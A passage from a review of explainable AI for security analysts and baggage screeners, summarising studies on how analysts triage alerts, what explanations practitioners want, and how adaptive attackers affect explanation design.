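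An explanation could instead follow the analyst's questions. In the table below, the answers about the account, the other machines and the known campaign come from Rastogi and colleagues' proposed explanation, and the rest are invented.

| Analyst's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Someone tried to log in to host01 as "admin" and failed |
| Is that a real account? | No, host01 has no such user |
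| Is this an isolated attempt? | No, the same address has tried other machines |
| Could it be harmless? | Nobody has scheduled a security test from that address |
| Does it fit a known attack? | It resembles a password-guessing campaign that other organisations have reported |
| What next? | Find out which machine is using the address, and escalate |

If the address belonged to the organisation's own security scanner, which tests machines for weaknesses, the log entry and feature scores would be the same. But the answer to "Could it be harmless?" would change, and the analyst could close the alert.

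An analyst can check the answers in the table, but those answers don't describe how the detector works. If the detector received only the log entry, it could not have used the list of valid accounts or other organisations' reports. An engineer trying to fix it would therefore still need the feature scores.

Another of Rastogi and colleagues' examples shows how such an explanation can go wrong. The explanation describes three log entries as an attack in which someone guesses a password, takes full control of the machine and possibly sends data out. The entries show one failed login and no successful one, so the break-in is an inference. The explanation also labels the activity as use of the Windows command shell, although the commands come from a Unix-like system. An analyst who checked each step would notice these problems, but one with hundreds of alerts waiting might accept the explanation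 because it sounds like a colleague's.

### Correct decisions without correct reasons

Analysts' own explanations may be a poor model for AI explanations. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases built from real alerts from their own operations centre. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to write down why.

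The 12 analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but correctly explained only 22 of those decisions. For example, 11 of the 12 recognised that some unusual traffic from software developers was harmless, but only one could explain why. Some said the traffic simply felt normal. When the alert concerned a machine contacting an attacker's server, some analysts gave the name of the alert as their reason for believing it.

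This doesn't prove that the analysts were guessing. They had about five minutes per case, and the researchers marked an explanation correct only if it showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst. But some correct decisions may well have been lucky. Four of the six cases were classed as false alarms, so anyone who dismissed every alarm would have been right 67% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about one of those four, which a footnote describes as a true alarm, but leaving it out would barely change the overall result.

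Kaufman and Kirsh recorded radiologists giving detailed reasons to a colleague, but a designer who recorded these analysts would often have collected vague remarks or copies of the software's own output. The study suggests that the three best performers are a better model. They compared several parts of the log, checked them against a database of the organisation's machines and looked for related events. Experience and confidence did not predict who explained well, so designers can't simply pick the most senior analysts to study.

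Many participants complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the database. An explanation that gathered this information in one place could help even if nobody knew exactly how analysts think.

### What practitioners ask for

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine-learning tools and four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and the history of the file or address in question. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would help, but few had used them. Only three had encountered highlighted features in a real tool, and seven had seen confidence scores.

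Ten participants wanted explanations to help them judge whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the security event. Nobody mentioned the model's confidence as useful for understanding an event. One manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's "check engine light", which signals a problem without identifying it. Participants wanted to know who might be attacking, how the event related to earlier ones, and what to do next.

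Advice on what to do next could also do the most damage if it is wrong. The same manager warned that specific instructions are riskier than a general explanation. Another said his centre already had playbooks, or approved procedures for handling common alerts, which a tool's advice might duplicate or contradict.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 practitioners and interviewed 24, and their results support fitting explanations to the task. Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary and a recommended action. Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that linked several alerts, and Tier 3 analysts wanted details of the model. Several people with more than three years' experience found step-by-step guidance less relevant but thought it would help newcomers.

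Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. Before making matched explanations more persuasive, designers therefore have reason to measure how often analysts catch wrong output.

Both studies report what people say they want. Only two of Mink and colleagues' participants were security analysts by job title, while seven were managers, who may value explanations for different reasons. For instance, managers have to justify decisions to customers, and confidence scores are easy to communicate.

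### A tool that analysts rarely opened

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added explanations to a tool that 11 analysts already used at work. A model classified files as malicious or benign, and the new feature used a version of SHAP to rank the ten file characteristics that most influenced the result. The researchers recorded analysts' clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

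The model triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts escalated 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened an older form of explanation in two of the nine cases escalated before the change, and the new form in two of the eight escalated afterwards. The researchers found no improvement in the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but four opened explanations are far too few to reveal one. Explanations also had little opportunity to change decisions, because analysts agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 escalated cases where it gave a clear answer.

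Part of the problem was that the explanations were in a separate program, inside a menu that analysts had to expand, and that some analysts had missed the training session. But the researchers also concluded that they had wrongly assumed analysts were trying to understand the model. The model was one of several detectors, which sometimes contradicted one another, and looking at the suspicious file was often quicker than working out why a detector had flagged it.

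The people who maintained the model were more interested. In follow-up interviews, three of them described searching for wrong predictions and deciding which files to add to the training data. This fits Dhar and colleagues' view that different users need different explanations, and suggests the tool had reached the wrong users. The maintainers also wanted a confidence score, which the tool lacked.

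The failure is consistent with Kaufman and Kirsh's principle, since the explanations matched neither the analysts' reasoning nor their task. But it supports the principle only weakly, because the analysts might not have read a matched explanation hidden in the same menu either. Only one of the 11 analysts completed the researchers' questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, so what the others thought of the explanations is unknown.

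### Explanations from language models

Language models make it much easier to translate feature scores into analysts' terms. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the main barriers to using explanations include a mismatch with operational security concepts, poor integration with existing tools, and delays during live investigations. The survey describes a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model extra information about network protocols and the surrounding events. Analysts judged the resulting explanations more accurate and more useful for deciding what to do than the model's ordinary output.

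*PROVEX* (2025) instead organises an alert around who was involved, what happened and why the model flagged it. For example, a web server starts a command shell for the first time, and the shell then reads a sensitive file. The evidence that this helps is the researchers' own analysis of an attack scenario and feedback from their peers.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tests explanations in AI assistants on security practitioners. It compares written reasons, displays of confidence, counterfactuals and combinations of these, and reports that the style of explanation significantly affected decision accuracy, mental effort and how well trust matched the system's reliability. This is good evidence that format matters, but it doesn't show whether matching an analyst's reasoning helps, because written reasons can follow an analyst's line of questions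 or ignore it completely.

Rastogi and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of matching explanations to how analysts reason. They describe a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to the analyst's role and situation.

| | Basic explanations | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per alert | 4.1 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
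| Trust in line with the model's confidence | 64% of the time | 82% of the time |

Mental effort was also 18% lower with the adapted explanations, but the paper does not state how many analysts took part or how often they were right. Its trust measure is also a poor substitute for appropriate reliance, because an analyst who trusts a confidently wrong model would score well. Matching explanations to how cybersecurity analysts reason will remain a well-developed proposal with very little evidence until someone repeats the comparison with a known number of analysts and some deliberately wrong alerts.

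Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations shifted security professionals' attention from the original signal to the explanation itself. The professionals alternated between deferring to the AI and doubting it, and when they overruled it, they partly considered whether they could defend the decision later. The researchers conclude that explanations redistribute mental effort rather than remove it. Analysts who triage faster may therefore be checking the explanation and skipping the logs.

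### Baggage screening

A baggage screener has a few seconds to search an X-ray image of overlapping objects, coloured by material. Nearly all bags are harmless. Some machines also detect possible explosives and draw a box around them, much as a heat map marks an area on a chest X-ray.

These boxes are hard to use well because real threats are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 100,000 bags contain a prohibited item. The machine marks 90 of those bags and 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,995. Fewer than 2% of the 5,085 marked bags therefore contain a prohibited item. Screeners who learn that the boxes are almost always wrong may start dismissing them too quickly. If they also assume that unmarked bags are safe, they will miss the ten prohibited items that the machine didn't mark.

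An explanation that matches how screeners reason might add a description to the box drawn around an item, such as "dense block with a wire leading to a battery". The screener could look for each part and perhaps recognise an electric toothbrush. This would be equivalent to naming a finding in radiology, and would give the screener a reason to reject a particular box without ignoring boxes in general. The description would have to be very short, and might work best as a label on the image.

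Such labels are less useful when a screener can't check them by eye, as a radiologist checks for haze. For example, a machine may flag a block of cheese because its density is similar to that of an explosive. The screener can send the bag to be opened, which settles most doubts within minutes, so a false alarm is easier to correct than a false diagnosis of cancer. But a missed weapon leaves no record, so screeners get little feedback about their most serious mistakes.

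Kaufman and Kirsh's study provides no direct evidence about screeners, and it is unclear what the medical results imply for them. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, boxes on chest X-rays led physicians to agree with the AI sooner, whether it was right or wrong. Airports are well placed to test whether labels would work better, because many already insert images of fictional threats into the stream of real bags to test screeners' attention. Researchers could randomly assign screeners to see plain or labelled boxes, leave some fictional threats unmarked, and count how many each group missed.

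### Opponents who adapt

Unlike radiologists, security analysts face attackers who change their methods to avoid detection. One manager in Mink and colleagues' study estimated that even the best analysts' detection rules last 30 to 90 days, and that a machine-learning model might last 90 days to six months. If this one person's estimates are roughly right, an explanation built around the signs that experts look for today could be out of date before researchers finish studying those experts.

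The questions analysts ask should stay useful for longer than the signs they look for. Next year, they will probably still need to know whether an account is real, whether the activity is normal for the organisation and what else happened at the same time. Designers can therefore make explanations follow the order of these questions and update the evidence separately. Similar past cases cited in explanations can also become outdated. The manager suggested limiting them to the previous 90 to 120 days, since recent attacks are more likely to belong to the same campaign.

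Attackers can also exploit experts' habits. Because most alerts have harmless causes, analysts get used to looking for one. If an attacker's activity resembles routine maintenance, an explanation system could suggest the harmless cause that the analyst expects. An explanation that matches how the analyst reasons would then make the mistake more convincing. If the attacker has left evidence against the harmless cause, showing it, as Miller's evaluative AI would, offers some protection.

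New kinds of attack strengthen the case for teaching experts what a model has learned. A researcher interviewed by Mink and colleagues wanted to see how a model had changed after retraining, because this could reveal how attackers had changed. An explanation limited to familiar attack patterns would leave out that information.

Detailed explanations also risk revealing a system's rules to attackers, which is less of a concern in hospitals. One of Mink and colleagues' participants noted that attackers can send large amounts of traffic to work out which rules a system uses. If attackers obtained an explanation that revealed those rules, they wouldn't need to do this. Yet only four of the 18 participants mentioned resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool.

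Secrecy also has a drawback, since analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they had little respect for commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and hid their logic. A reasonable compromise is to show analysts the evidence about an event, such as the repeated logins, and show the detector's exact rules and thresholds only to the people who maintain it. This would suit most analysts, who mainly want to understand the event, but it would make it harder for them to discover when the detector is at fault.
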